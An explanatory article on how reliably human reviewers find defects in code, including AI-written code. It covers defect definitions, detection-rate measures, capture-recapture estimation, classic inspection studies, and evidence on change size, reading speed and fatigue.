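# How well people find defects in large codebases written by AI

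## What counts as finding a defect

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program and looks for mistakes. Since the 1970s, software engineers have studied how many mistakes reviewers catch. AI systems now write much of the code that people review, and people's verdicts on that code help train the systems, so a missed mistake can harm both the program and the training. How well people do depends partly on what counts as finding a mistake, and researchers have used conflicting definitions.

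### Code, changes and reviewers

A codebase is all the source code for a program, from a few files to millions of lines. Developers keep it in a repository, which stores the code and records each change, called a commit, with its author and date. To change a shared codebase, a developer usually opens a pull request, which contains the proposed change and a description. Colleagues can read and discuss it before anyone merges the change into the main version.

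Formal inspection is the oldest organised form of review. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes how IBM ran it. A team of about four (a moderator, the designer, the coder and a tester) went through an overview, individual preparation, a meeting, rework and a follow-up. At the meeting, one member paraphrased the work aloud, covering every piece of logic at least once, while the team looked for errors and left solutions for later. Sessions lasted two hours at most. For systems software, a full round took the team about 90 to 100 person-hours.

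Few teams work like that now. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (Davila and Nunes, 2021) surveys 139 papers on the lighter practice that replaced it. A developer submits a small change through a tool such as GitHub, which notifies one or more reviewers. Each reviewer reads the change separately, when it suits them, and leaves comments. They then accept the change, reject it or ask for rework, which starts another round. The process has no strict rules, so a reviewer may have studied a "reviewed" change for an afternoon or only glanced at it.

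The code's author may also be a machine. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (Risse and Böhme, 2026) defines software agents as systems in which a large language model uses external tools, such as a command line or a file reader, to reach a goal. A coding agent is a software agent that writes and changes code over many steps with little human input.

Developers also use people's judgments of such code as human rewards when they train models to code. They ask people to rate a model's attempts or to pick the better of two. The reward is a number that training pushes the model to increase, and it comes either from those judgments or from a second model that has learned to imitate them. A person who approves defective code therefore pushes the model toward writing more of it.

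### Wrong behaviour and poor maintainability

Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, found three meanings of "defect" in the research on reviews. Some authors count only what makes the running program fail. Others count any incorrect code, whether or not it causes a failure. The broadest meaning covers every departure from good quality, and one well-known training guide even counts a defect each time a programmer changes the program.

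The most important distinction is between functional defects and maintainability problems. A functional defect is a flaw, such as a missing check on a value or a wrong comparison, that makes code behave wrongly, insecurely or differently from what was intended. This is the ordinary sense of "defect". A maintainability problem, which Mäntylä and Lassenius call an evolvability defect, makes code harder to understand or change without affecting its behaviour. Typical examples are uninformative names and duplicated passages.

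Reviewers mostly report maintainability problems. Mäntylä and Lassenius sat in on nine review sessions at a software company and collected the logs of 23 student reviews, which together produced 759 findings. In both groups, more than 70 percent of the findings concerned maintainability. Only about 20 percent of the company's findings and 13 percent of the students' were functional, and the rest were mistaken. The functional shares may be too high, since the researchers classed a finding as functional whenever they were unsure and could not ask the author. An earlier study by Siy and Votta, which they cite, found similar shares, with 18 percent functional, 60 percent maintainability and 22 percent mistaken.

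At the company's ratio, a team that logs 100 findings has found about 20 things that could make the program misbehave. Counting all 100 makes the review look about five times as successful at catching faults as it was. It also hides a difference in difficulty, because a reader can often spot a long function or a bad name without working out what the program does, and could make many such comments while missing that the result is wrong.

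The comments are still useful. In one experiment that Mäntylä and Lassenius cite, programmers took 28 percent longer to add features to the worse structured of two otherwise equivalent systems, and 36 percent longer to fix errors in it. But making code easier to change is a different benefit from finding broken code, and a study of whether people notice broken code has to count it separately.

### Four measures

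Four figures recur in the literature.

- **Detection rate** is the share of the defects present in the code that the reviewer finds. Other names for it are recall, yield and effectiveness.
- **A false alarm** is a report of a defect where there is none. The share of reports that are correct is the reviewer's precision. (The opposite error, passing defective work as correct, is a false approval.)
- **Defects found per hour** measures what the review costs.
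- **Defects found per thousand lines** relates the catch to the amount of code.

Suppose a change of 500 lines contains ten functional defects, and two people review it.

| | Slow reviewer | Quick reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 4 hours | 30 minutes |
| Reports of wrong behaviour | 10 | 3 |
| Correct reports | 8 | 3 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 30% |
| False alarms among the reports | 20% | 0% |
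| Defects found per hour | 2 | 6 |
| Defects found per thousand lines | 16 | 6 |

The quick reviewer finds three times as many defects per hour and reports no false ones, but misses seven of the ten defects. If this reviewer also leaves 12 remarks about naming and layout, and someone counts those as defects, the total rises to 15 findings, or 30 per thousand lines. The quick reviewer then leads on every measure except the detection rate.

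Another weakness of defects per thousand lines is that it depends on both how well the reviewer searched and how many defects the code contained. Finding 16 per thousand lines is good if there were 20 to find, but poor if there were 100. Some organisations have nonetheless set limits on the measure, treating a low figure as a sign of careless inspection and a high one as a sign of bad work by the author. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, point out that this tempts inspectors to find just enough defects to pass, whatever the state of the document.

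The terms can also be misleading. Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, use "fault detection rate" to mean faults found per unit of time, and list it under cost. They report the percentage of faults found separately, under effectiveness.

### The missing total

Of the four, only the detection rate measures how much reviewers miss, and it is the hardest to obtain because nobody knows how many defects real code holds. Fagan's paper gives an early example of estimating it. For one business program, inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements and unit testing found another 8, while acceptance testing and six months of use found none. Fagan divided 38 by 46 to get 82 percent. But the 46 counts only the errors found by then, and the program may have held more.

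Recent work with AI shows that code can contain many more defects than its recorded bugs. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) listed 2,457 bugs that were present in 20 open-source repositories in January 2025 and that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They then had coding agents search the January 2025 code. Most of what the agents reported was not on the list, but a panel of AI judges confirmed 84 percent of a sample of these unlisted findings as real, and its verdicts largely agreed with those of a human grader. Human experts who checked agents' reports for *Active-SWE* (2026) found the same pattern on a smaller scale, with only a tenth to a half of the valid reports, depending on the model, matching a recorded bug. Scoring these agents against the recorded bugs alone would have marked many real defects as false alarms.

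Researchers have three main ways round the missing total. All of them tend to flatter the reviewer.

One way to measure detection is to plant defects in a program. If a researcher seeds 20 defects and the reviewer finds 15, the detection rate for those 20 is 75 percent. In 1972, Harlan Mills proposed using this rate to estimate the number of genuine defects too. Suppose the reviewer also finds 30 genuine defects. If genuine defects are as easy to find as seeded ones, those 30 are three-quarters of the total, so the program contained 40 genuine defects and 10 remain.

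This estimate assumes that seeded defects are as easy to find as natural ones. Briand and colleagues cite the objection of Musa and others that seeded defects are much easier to find. If the reviewer caught only half of the genuine defects, there would be 60 of them, with 30 still in the code rather than 10. A good compromise is to reinsert mistakes that programmers really made. Basili and Selby partly did this. Their four small programs contained 34 known faults, of which some were original, some were recorded during development and reinserted, and some were invented. This makes the defects more realistic, but a program small enough for a controlled experiment is still very different from a large codebase.

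Another way is to wait for escaped defects, which are defects that passed review and came to light later. If researchers can trace a defect's repair back to the change that introduced the defect, they know which review missed it. The standard tracing method is SZZ, named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. For each line that the repair removed or altered, it finds the earlier commit that last changed that line.

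This method often misses or misidentifies the commit that caused a defect. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) tested it on unusually good data, 76,046 pairs of commits from the Linux kernel, whose developers label a repair with the commit that caused the problem. SZZ could not trace about 17.5 percent of the repairs, mainly because a repair that only adds lines, such as a forgotten check, leaves no old line to look up. In over 13 percent of cases, the repair and the change that caused the problem had no file in common. Risse and Böhme score the methods on kernel data by F1, a combined measure of precision and recall on which 1 is perfect. The original 2005 method gets 0.54, the best method of 2025 gets 0.64, and an AI agent that searches the project's history gets 0.81. On average, about half of the commits that the original method picked out were wrong, which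 is a reason for caution about older studies that trace particular bugs to particular reviews.

Some defects take years to surface, a problem that better tracing would not solve. Paina and colleagues estimate from the pace of repairs that maintainers would fix between 5,200 and 5,900 of the bugs in their snapshots within five years, and between 7,200 and 9,400 within ten. A count that stopped after 18 months would include fewer than half of the bugs fixed within five years. Defects still hidden when the count stops are missing from the total, so the detection rate comes out too high.

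### Estimating from overlap

The remaining way needs neither planted defects nor patience. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch carry a mark. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) dates the method's arrival in software inspection to 1992. Two reviewers read the same code independently, and each serves as one round of trapping. If they find *n*₁ and *n*₂ defects, with *m* in common, the estimated total is

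*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose reviewer A finds 12 defects and reviewer B finds 10, with 6 in common. B has found half of A's defects. If B is equally good at finding the ones A missed, then B's 10 are half of all the defects, and the total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they have found 16 different defects, so about 4 remain. On this estimate, A found 60 percent of the total, B found 50 percent, and together they found 80 percent.

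The estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all defects are equally easy for a given reviewer to find. Real defects differ a great deal in difficulty. If the example also contained ten subtle defects that neither reviewer could see, A would still find 12, B would still find 10, and they would still share 6, so the formula would still give 20 when the truth is 30. The estimate also comes out too low when reviewers talk to each other, since their lists grow more alike. Specialization makes it too high. If A looks only for security holes and B only for arithmetic slips, they might share 2 finds rather than 6, and the estimate would rise to 60. Someone also has to remove the false alarms and decide when two differently worded reports describe the same defect.

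Capture-recapture usually underestimates the number of defects. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, attributes this to assumptions that software does not fully meet. Briand and colleagues tested six versions of the method on inspections by NASA professionals, using requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough. Most had median underestimates of more than 20 percent, and the ones that came closer sometimes gave estimates that were far too high. The documents were in plain English, so the exact figures may not carry over to code. Still, estimates from two reviewers, the most convenient number, are among the least reliable.

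Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, prove that the overlap formula still gives a minimum for the number of defects missed, provided that one party's finding a defect never makes the other less likely to find it. In the example, A alone found 6, B alone found 4, and both found 6, so at least 6 × 4 / 6 = 4 defects remain. The pair's joint detection rate is therefore at most 80 percent and could be far lower. If the two specialize in different kinds of defects, the condition can fail, and fewer defects may remain than the formula gives.

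The minimum is also weak when the two reviewers tend to find the same defects, as two copies of one AI model do. Paina and colleagues ran the same model repeatedly and compared bugs of the same type. The runs overlapped with each other a median of 6.3 times as much as with the maintainers' fixes. Two such runs used as A and B would miss mostly the same defects, and their close agreement would make it seem that little was left to find.

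Chang and Zhang show that judging a random sample of what nobody flagged is the only check that works without assumptions about the finders. In their example, reviewers left 800 of 1,000 items unflagged, and judging 192 of those is enough to estimate the missed items as a share of all 1,000 to within 5 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. But their proof assumes that the final assessor's verdicts are correct. With code, the assessor can also overlook defects, so the check's accuracy depends on the extra time, tests or tools the assessor brings to the sample.

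## How many defects reviewers find in code written by people

In some studies, reviewers found up to 93 percent of the defects in other people's code, but in one experiment, moderately experienced reviewers missed every defect that the researchers had not planted. Skill explains part of the gap, and much of the rest depends on how many people read the code, how long they spent on it and how the researchers determined which defects it contained.

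### Formal inspection

The 82 percent that Fagan reported in 1976 came from a program at the insurer Aetna. Two programmers wrote its 4,439 COBOL statements, and teams of three to five people inspected them. At the speeds Fagan gives, inspecting the code alone would have taken about six hours of preparation and eight hours of meetings.

Fagan gives only a combined figure for two inspections, one of the design and one of the finished code. Some of the errors never reached the code, so the figure is not a detection rate for reading code.

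Fagan also compared inspection with the walk-through, a less formal kind of group reading. In later testing, an inspected sample of IBM software had 38 percent fewer errors per thousand lines than a sample that had received only a walk-through. He cautioned that IBM's results depended on many factors and did not represent every situation.

*A Review of Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and Votta, 1995) gathers results from the next two decades. Four of its cases, including Aetna's, give a detection rate or the numbers needed to calculate one.

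| Program | Reviewers | Defects in the total | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aetna, 4,439 statements | Teams of three to five | Those found by the end of six months' use | 82% |
| IBM, 6,000 lines | Company inspectors | Those found over the program's life | 93% |
| Project at the computer maker Bull HN | Company inspectors | Those found by the end of system testing | 70% |
| C program, over 4,000 lines | 14 graduate students | 45 seeded defects | 67% |

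The three company totals include only defects that somebody eventually found, so reviewers probably caught a smaller share than the reported rates suggest. The students' total is more reliable, but the researchers had planted the kinds of defects that the students' four-stage procedure targeted. The students also spent 66 person-hours on the program, far more than reviewers spend on most changes today.

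Inspections can also do well on such counts while missing the defects that users run into. The survey describes an organisation where inspections reduced the number of defects testers found but did not significantly change the number customers reported. Its inspectors had learned how to run the meetings but had received little guidance on how to read code. After one group of 30 to 35 professionals took a day and a half of training in reading code, customers reported 90 percent fewer defects in its software, while two groups without the training saw no change. This is only one case, but it suggests that the meeting procedure alone was not enough.

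### Reading compared with testing

Basili and Selby studied individuals rather than teams, using small programs whose faults the researchers already knew. The participants were 32 professionals from NASA and a contractor, who averaged ten years' experience, and 42 students, who averaged less than two.

Each person worked on three programs on separate days and used a different technique on each. In code reading, people received the specification and the uncommented source code, and could not run the program. They worked out what each small part did, combined these findings into a description of the whole program, and compared it with the specification. In functional testing, people saw only the specification, chose inputs based on it, and ran the program on them. In structural testing, they chose inputs to make every statement run at least once.

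The professionals found 16 percentage points more of the faults by reading than by testing (95 percent confidence interval: 10 to 22), and they also found more faults per hour by reading. NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory likewise concluded, in *A comparison of software verification techniques*, that reading detected the most errors at the lowest cost. But in one group of students, reading did only about as well as functional testing, and in the other, all three techniques did equally well.

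The professionals also estimated what share of the faults they had found. Their estimates were most accurate after reading the code and least accurate after functional testing.

The advantage of reading may not be general, however. Earlier experiments, in which people read without a set method, had shown very little difference between reading and testing, so the step-by-step method may explain some of the advantage. The results may also depend on whether the faults were seeded. In a later version of the experiment, moderately experienced readers found none of the faults that were in the programs before the researchers added their own, while functional testers with similar experience found many of them. If that pattern is common, experiments with seeded defects overestimate the ability of readers in particular.

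The size of the program may be another limit. Basili and Selby's readers were better than the testers at finding interface faults, which arise when one part of a program makes a wrong assumption about another. But Porter and colleagues, in their 1995 survey, cite evidence that almost half of the defects found in testing are interface defects, and they infer that inspectors are not catching them well. An inspector with one module of a large system often has only one of the two parts involved, whereas someone reading a small program can look at both.

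### Differences between reviewers

Basili and Selby saw large differences between people using the same technique, and security reviews show them too. In one experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand. It contained seven known vulnerabilities of three common types:

- SQL injection, which lets an attacker slip commands into a database query
- cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another user's browser
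- cross-site request forgery, which tricks a logged-in user's browser into sending a request the user never intended

None of the 30 developers found all seven vulnerabilities. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate or effective. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so the developers probably differed in how readily they reported a suspicion as well as in how well they read the code. The average detection rate is a poor predictor of how many vulnerabilities any one developer would find.

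Many reviewers may not be looking for security flaws. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners about security in code review. Most developers did not immediately mention security as something they focus on.

Another experiment tested whether it helps to tell reviewers what to look for, using a vulnerability caused by a program's failure to check its input properly. Many of the developers who had overlooked it found it once the researchers warned them that it was there, so inattention explains some of the misses. But 60 participants still could not recognise the flaw when they were looking for it.

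### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose each of two reviewers finds a share *d* of the defects, independently of the other. Each misses 1 − *d*, so both miss (1 − *d*)², and together they find

1 − (1 − *d*)²

If two reviewers each find half of the defects, and what one finds doesn't depend on what the other finds, together they find 75 percent, or 51 percent if each finds 30 percent. Each extra reviewer adds less than the one before, because fewer defects remain.

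Like capture-recapture, the formula assumes that every defect is equally easy to find. If some are easier than others, reviewers tend to find the same ones, and the pair finds fewer than the formula predicts. The shortfall equals the variance of the chance of detection across the defects. Suppose each reviewer has an 80 percent chance of finding any defect in the easy half and a 20 percent chance of finding any in the hard half. A single reviewer still finds 50 percent on average. Two reviewers together find 96 percent of the easy defects but only 36 percent of the hard ones, or 66 percent overall instead of the predicted 75.

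| Number of reviewers | All defects equally hard | Half easy, half hard | Half obvious, half invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 66% | 50% |
| 4 | 94% | 79% | 50% |

In the last column, everyone finds the obvious half and nobody ever finds the rest, so extra reviewers add nothing.

The best evidence on real teams comes from *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997). For 18 months, the researchers randomly varied how a team at Lucent Technologies inspected its code while it built a compiler for a telephone switching system. The compiler had more than 55,000 new lines of C++. The reviewers came mainly from a pool of 11 experienced developers, few of whom knew C++ well. They inspected the code in units of about 300 lines, usually spending at most two hours on each, and then held a meeting. The researchers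 assigned one, two or four reviewers to each session, sometimes had two separate teams inspect the same unit, and collected data on 88 inspections in all.

Two reviewers found more defects than one. Four found no more than two did, and splitting four people into two pairs did not help either. The researchers did not know how many defects the code contained, so they measured defects found per thousand lines. Only 7 single-session inspections had one reviewer and only 13 had four, so the researchers could have missed a modest benefit from the third and fourth reviewers.

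Reviewers in the same inspection rarely found the same defects. The median overlap between their lists was zero in both the two-person and the four-person inspections.

That could have happened by chance, even if the reviewers did not have complementary talents. A typical inspection found only three or four defects, and some of those were first noticed at the meeting, so they were on no reviewer's list. With so few on the lists, two independent reviewers who each found a third of the defects would usually have none in common. The Lucent results therefore neither confirm nor rule out the overlap that should occur because some defects are easier to find than others.

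Porter and colleagues point to meetings as the reason larger teams did no better. Larger teams rejected more of the issues their members had raised, possibly including some real defects, and their meetings found no more new defects than those of smaller teams. An earlier survey by Porter and colleagues lists other ways groups lose what their members could contribute: some people leave the work to others, some go along with the majority, and some keep quiet for fear of asking a stupid question. Reviewing separately through a tool avoids the meeting, but a reviewer who can see that a colleague has already approved a change may still put in less effort.

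### Why inspection figures do not carry over

Most changes today get a light review, which lacks several things that produced the high figures, including a team of reviewers. If four independent reviewers together find 82 percent of the defects, each finds only about 35 percent. Each reviewer's share would be higher if they tended to find the same defects, but still well below the team's.

Holding a review meeting can also affect how many defects reviewers find. At Lucent, 30 percent of the defects first came up in the meeting. Other researchers put this share at about 25 percent and about 5 percent, so dropping the meeting could mean missing many defects or only a few.

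Inspectors also had help and time that many reviewers now lack. Fagan told teams to study checklists and the kinds of errors found in recent inspections, and a moderator checked that the author had resolved every problem. The Lucent inspections used no checklists, but they took a median of 22 person-hours per thousand lines, and about ten working days passed before the meeting. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reports that at Microsoft the median time from the request for a review to the last approval was about 24 hours. Developers spend about six hours a week reviewing other people's changes.

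### What reviewers comment on

For light review, much of the evidence is indirect. It concerns what reviewers write and what later goes wrong in the code.

At Microsoft, about 15 percent of review comments pointed to a possible defect, and at least half concerned maintainability. Formal inspections produced a similar mix. At Lucent, 18 percent of the issues recorded in inspection meetings were true defects. Siy and Votta's study reports exactly the same breakdown, probably because both sets of figures come from the same inspections.

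At Lucent, the private notes reviewers made while preparing for meetings were less accurate than the lists the meetings produced. About half of the issues in the notes were false alarms, and only 13 percent were true defects. In a light review, such notes may go straight to the author, who then has to sort them.

Maintainability comments are not all trivial. In the company that Mäntylä and Lassenius observed, 55 percent of them concerned the structure of the code, such as a function that belonged in a different module. About a third concerned names, code comments and other documentation, and only about a tenth concerned layout.

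### Whether reviewed code has fewer defects later

In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) tested whether software components had fewer defects after release when a larger share of their changes had been reviewed. They studied four releases of three large open-source systems: Qt, a framework for building applications, and VTK and ITK, which process images. They counted the defects that developers fixed in each component in the six months after release, and allowed for factors such as its size, earlier defects and number of authors.

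In two of the four releases, Qt 5.0.0 and VTK, higher review coverage was associated with significantly fewer defects. In Qt 5.0.0, the researchers' model predicted at least one later defect in a typical component if fewer than 60 percent of its changes had been reviewed. But they rounded every positive prediction up to a whole number, so a prediction of one defect could have been a small fraction before rounding.

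A simpler comparison, which their counts make possible, gives a different picture. It shows how many components had at least one defect after release.

| Release | Components with every change reviewed | Other components |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
| Qt 5.1.0 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |
| VTK 5.10.0 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 14 of 162 (9%) |
| ITK 4.3.0 | 20 of 125 (16%) | 4 of 93 (4%) |

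Fully reviewed components had fewer defects in Qt, especially in the later release, but more in ITK, perhaps because developers take more care to review the parts most likely to break. When McIntosh and colleagues tested whether fully reviewed components had fewer defects, the result was significant only in Qt 5.1.0, one of the releases where their model had found no significant effect of review coverage. Because the releases with a significant effect change with the method, these results are weak evidence that coverage alone prevents defects.

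The way people reviewed code was more consistently linked to defects. In all three releases with enough data, components with full review coverage had more defects after release when more of their changes went through without discussion. In Qt 5.0.0, the model predicted five defects in a component where at least 84 percent of the changes were approved only by the people who wrote them.

Even this may not be an effect of review. Several of the Qt components with the least discussion existed to support programs written for an older version, and the researchers suggest that the team had shifted its attention to newer features. Developers who had lost interest in that code might also have written and tested it less carefully. The study does show that reviewing every change doesn't guarantee that a component will be free of defects. In Qt 5.0.0, 87 percent of the components with later defects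 had had every change reviewed.

### Whether review is for finding bugs

Some engineers conclude that finding bugs is the wrong job to give reviewers. Czerwonka and colleagues cite the 15 percent figure to argue that reviews often fail to find the functional problems that should block a change. They think companies should be more selective about where they use reviews, which also take a lot of time and hold up work.

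*Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, a reply on the blog Entropic Thoughts, objects that the share of comments about defects is not a detection rate, because a reviewer who finds every defect but also leaves many remarks about style would have a low share. It adds that if reviews averaged four comments each, more than half of them would include one about a defect. That estimate is slightly too high. If 15 percent of comments were about defects and these were scattered at random, about 48 percent of reviews would include one, which is still substantial. But Czerwonka and colleagues were counting possible defects, and they point out that even fewer of these would be serious enough to block a change.

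The objection is right, but the detection rate for light review remains unknown. For an estimate, Entropic Thoughts cites a 2003 book for the claim that review finds an additional 60 percent of defects and takes 15 percent more time. The book predates GitHub, and its figure may not apply to how most teams now work.

In *What Is Code Review For?*, the programmer Glyph argues that teams should leave finding bugs to automated tests, security scanners and similar tools, because people tire, overlook what they are not looking for and stop noticing problems that keep recurring. He thinks reviewers should instead watch for repeated mistakes that call for a new automated check, and use reviews to teach and question the team's habits. He adds that most teams let almost anyone review code, but if the goal were to find bugs, it would make sense to allow only the most senior and careful engineers.

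The security experiments support Glyph's point about attention. His point about who reviews is weaker, because a team may accept less skilled reviewers to get through the work. Tests also miss defects, since they check only the behaviour that someone thought to test. Basili and Selby's professionals found more faults by reading than by testing, although they devised and ran their tests by hand. Automated tests take far less work to repeat, and Porter and colleagues were already warning in their 1995 survey that faster machines had changed the value of inspection.

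The most direct evidence that reviewers are worth keeping comes from code that had already been through some testing. At the company Mäntylä and Lassenius studied, developers ran quick functional tests before each review. Reviewers still reported about 80 functional defects in nine sessions, or roughly nine per session. The student teams, whose code had been through unit tests, reported about two per review, in programs averaging 188 lines. These counts, which include the doubtful cases, show that reviewers can catch defects that quick testing misses. Nobody knows how many defects the reviewers missed, so the counts don't show that a team can rely on reviewers to catch most of the defects left after quick testing.

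## How change size, reading speed and fatigue affect detection

Nobody knows the detection rate of light review. The most widely quoted numerical advice for raising it is to review no more than 400 lines at a time, without hurrying, and to stop after about an hour. This advice comes from a 2006 study at Cisco.

A larger change gives the reviewer more code to read and more to keep in mind at once. If the reviewer allots no extra time, each line gets less of it. If the reviewer takes longer, their attention may fade before the end. The remedy depends on which of these causes the reviewer to miss defects. A reviewer who is only short of time can handle 2,000 lines by setting aside enough hours. If attention fades, the reviewer needs breaks or a fresh reader needs to take over. If the change is too large to keep in mind, the author has to split it.

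### The Cisco study

Smart Bear Software sold a review tool called Code Collaborator. For ten months, 50 Cisco developers on three continents used it to review every change to MeetingPlace, Cisco's audio and video conferencing system, before the change entered the shared code. The tool recorded the number of lines, the time people spent and the defects they logged. In an article for CM Crossroads, Smart Bear reports 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. The average of 1,280 lines per review is more than three times the limit Smart Bear later recommended, though a few enormous reviews may have raised it considerably.

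Smart Bear's advice was to:

- review fewer than 200 to 400 lines at a time
- read fewer than 300 to 500 lines an hour
- stop after 60 to 90 minutes
- expect to find about 15 defects an hour.

The limits on size and speed are based on the number of defects that reviewers found per thousand lines, which dropped sharply once a review exceeded 200 lines. Conley quotes the study's figures on speed in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a summary of the book chapter that describes the study in full. Reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour found more defects per thousand lines than average. At speeds above 450 lines an hour, the number found per thousand lines was below average in 87 percent of cases.

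The defect counts are less reliable than you might expect from a study this large. Smart Bear did not fully trust the defects logged in the tool, so it picked 300 of the 2,500 reviews at random and counted defects from their discussions. In 61 percent of these reviews, reviewers had found no defects, leaving about 117 with at least one.

Smart Bear also counted as a defect any change to the code that would not have happened without the review, including a clearer name or a better comment. Its founder, Jason Cohen, told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that it was important to count every line in a file, including comments and blank lines, because reviewers often find problems in comments. Mäntylä and Lassenius saw that about 20 percent of findings at their company were functional. If the mix at Cisco was similar, 15 finds an hour would include only about three functional defects.

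The company had a commercial interest in the results. SmartBear, as it now spells its name, presents the study on a product page alongside a Cisco manager's recommendation of the tool. Cohen told Dr. Dobb's that the tool saved six and a half hours per review compared with formal inspection, with no change in defect density. But according to the study, nobody at Cisco ran formal inspections on the same code, so Smart Bear used published figures from other projects for the comparison. This claim would help most to sell the tool but has the weakest support. The limits on size and speed are better supported because they come from Cisco's own reviews.

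### Why finds per thousand lines fall with size

According to Conley, the study also found that 94 percent of reviews produced fewer than 20 defects an hour, whatever their size, and concluded that reviewers find defects at a constant rate. If they do, large reviews will look worse on Smart Bear's main measure even when the reviewer is working just as well, because

defects found per thousand lines = 1,000 × defects found per hour / lines read per hour

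Suppose a reviewer finds 12 defects in every hour of work, and the code contains 80 defects per thousand lines.

| Lines in the change | Time spent | Lines read per hour | Defects found | Found per thousand lines | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 hour | 200 | 12 | 60 | 75% |
| 400 | 1 hour | 400 | 12 | 30 | 38% |
| 800 | 1 hour | 800 | 12 | 15 | 19% |
| 800 | 4 hours | 200 | 48 | 60 | 75% |

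When the reviewer spends an hour on each change, the number of defects found per thousand lines falls from 60 to 15 as the change grows to 800 lines. Spending four hours on the 800-line change brings the number back to 60. The one-hour review of that change misses 52 of its 64 defects because the reviewer has too little time. In this example, Smart Bear's charts of size and speed would show the same effect.

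Real reviewers are less regular than this. The 94 percent of reviews that found fewer than 20 defects an hour include those that found nothing, which were most of the sample, so the figure shows an upper limit, not a constant rate. Still, the example shows that a fall in defects found per thousand lines is evidence of a separate effect of size only if reviewers of large changes read at the same speed as other reviewers.

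Chance or differences in the code could also produce this pattern. One defect found in a 20-line change counts as 50 per thousand lines, and a 1,000-line change needs 50 finds to match that, so the highest rates will nearly always come from small changes. Large changes may also contain fewer defects per line to begin with, for instance when they move old files or add machine-generated ones.

Another problem with the time limit is that it doesn't follow from the size and speed limits. In the CM Crossroads article, Smart Bear reasons that if people should review at most 400 lines, at no more than 400 lines an hour, they should not review for more than an hour. But someone who reads 400 lines at 200 an hour obeys both limits and takes two hours. Dividing the largest size by the highest speed gives the *shortest* acceptable time for a 400-line review.

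Smart Bear adds that people's performance generally starts to drop after 60 to 90 minutes of concentrated effort, and Conley says that effectiveness dropped steeply after about an hour in the full study. Fatigue may explain this, but reviewers also find fewer defects as the easy ones run out. Suppose a change contains 16 defects, and in every half hour the reviewer finds half of those that remain. The reviewer then finds 8, 4, 2 and 1, which is 12 defects in the first hour and only 3 in the second, with no loss of concentration. Stopping after an hour might still be a sensible use of time, but it would leave four defects in the code instead of one.

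### Reading speed and detection rate

Better evidence on speed comes from the records that developers keep under the Personal Software Process, a method from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They time each stage of their work, review their own code, and log each defect with the stage at which they found it. Researchers can calculate a detection rate from the defects that turn up in later stages, though like Fagan's rate, it will tend to be too high.

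In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two sets of these records, covering 371 and 246 programs. Reading speed had a significant effect on the share of defects that developers removed, even after the researchers adjusted for each developer's ability. Without that adjustment, the harm from reading fast could be hidden, because able developers may both read faster and find more defects. Code reviews at the recommended speed of 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects.

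Paulk (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, used similar records from training classes. In one pair of his statistical models, reading speed helped predict how many defects per thousand lines were left for testing in 1,758 C programs, but not in 920 C++ programs. Programmer ability was a strong predictor for both languages.

The link between reading speed and detection is even weaker in industrial projects. *Composing Effective Software Security Assurance Workflows* (Nichols, McHale and colleagues, 2018) studied 35 projects at three organisations that used the team version of the method. At one organisation, which made business software, it compared each project's average reading speed with the average detection rate when developers reviewed their own code. Speed explained 8.7 percent of the variation in detection rate between projects, and none after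 adjusting for the small number of projects. The fitted detection rate rose slightly with speed instead of falling, from 19 percent of defects at 200 lines an hour to 23 percent at 400.

This is weak evidence that speed makes no difference. The organisation had only 16 projects, and averages don't show what happened in individual reviews. If the faster projects had more skilled developers, their skill could have offset the harm from speed, and Nichols and colleagues did not separate the two effects. No review in the data went faster than 500 lines an hour, so we can't tell from this result whether the same holds at 1,000.

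In projects where developers found a larger share of the defects in their own code, their colleagues also found a larger share in the inspection that followed, and this link explained 77.5 percent of the variation. Nichols and colleagues attribute it to the similar skills that the two kinds of review require. Differences in record keeping could also contribute, since a project that logs few defects in testing will appear to have a high detection rate at every earlier stage.

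The same records can be used to compare developers reviewing their own code with colleagues inspecting it. The speeds exclude time spent on the defects.

| Organisation | Review | Lines per hour of work | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business software | By the author | 332 | 25% |
| Business software | By colleagues | 64 | 65% |
| Avionics | By the author | 709 | 14% |
| Avionics | By colleagues | 214 | 68% |

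Colleagues spent three to five times as long on each line as the author did and found far more defects. But they had not written the code and did not share the author's assumptions about it, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the extra time.

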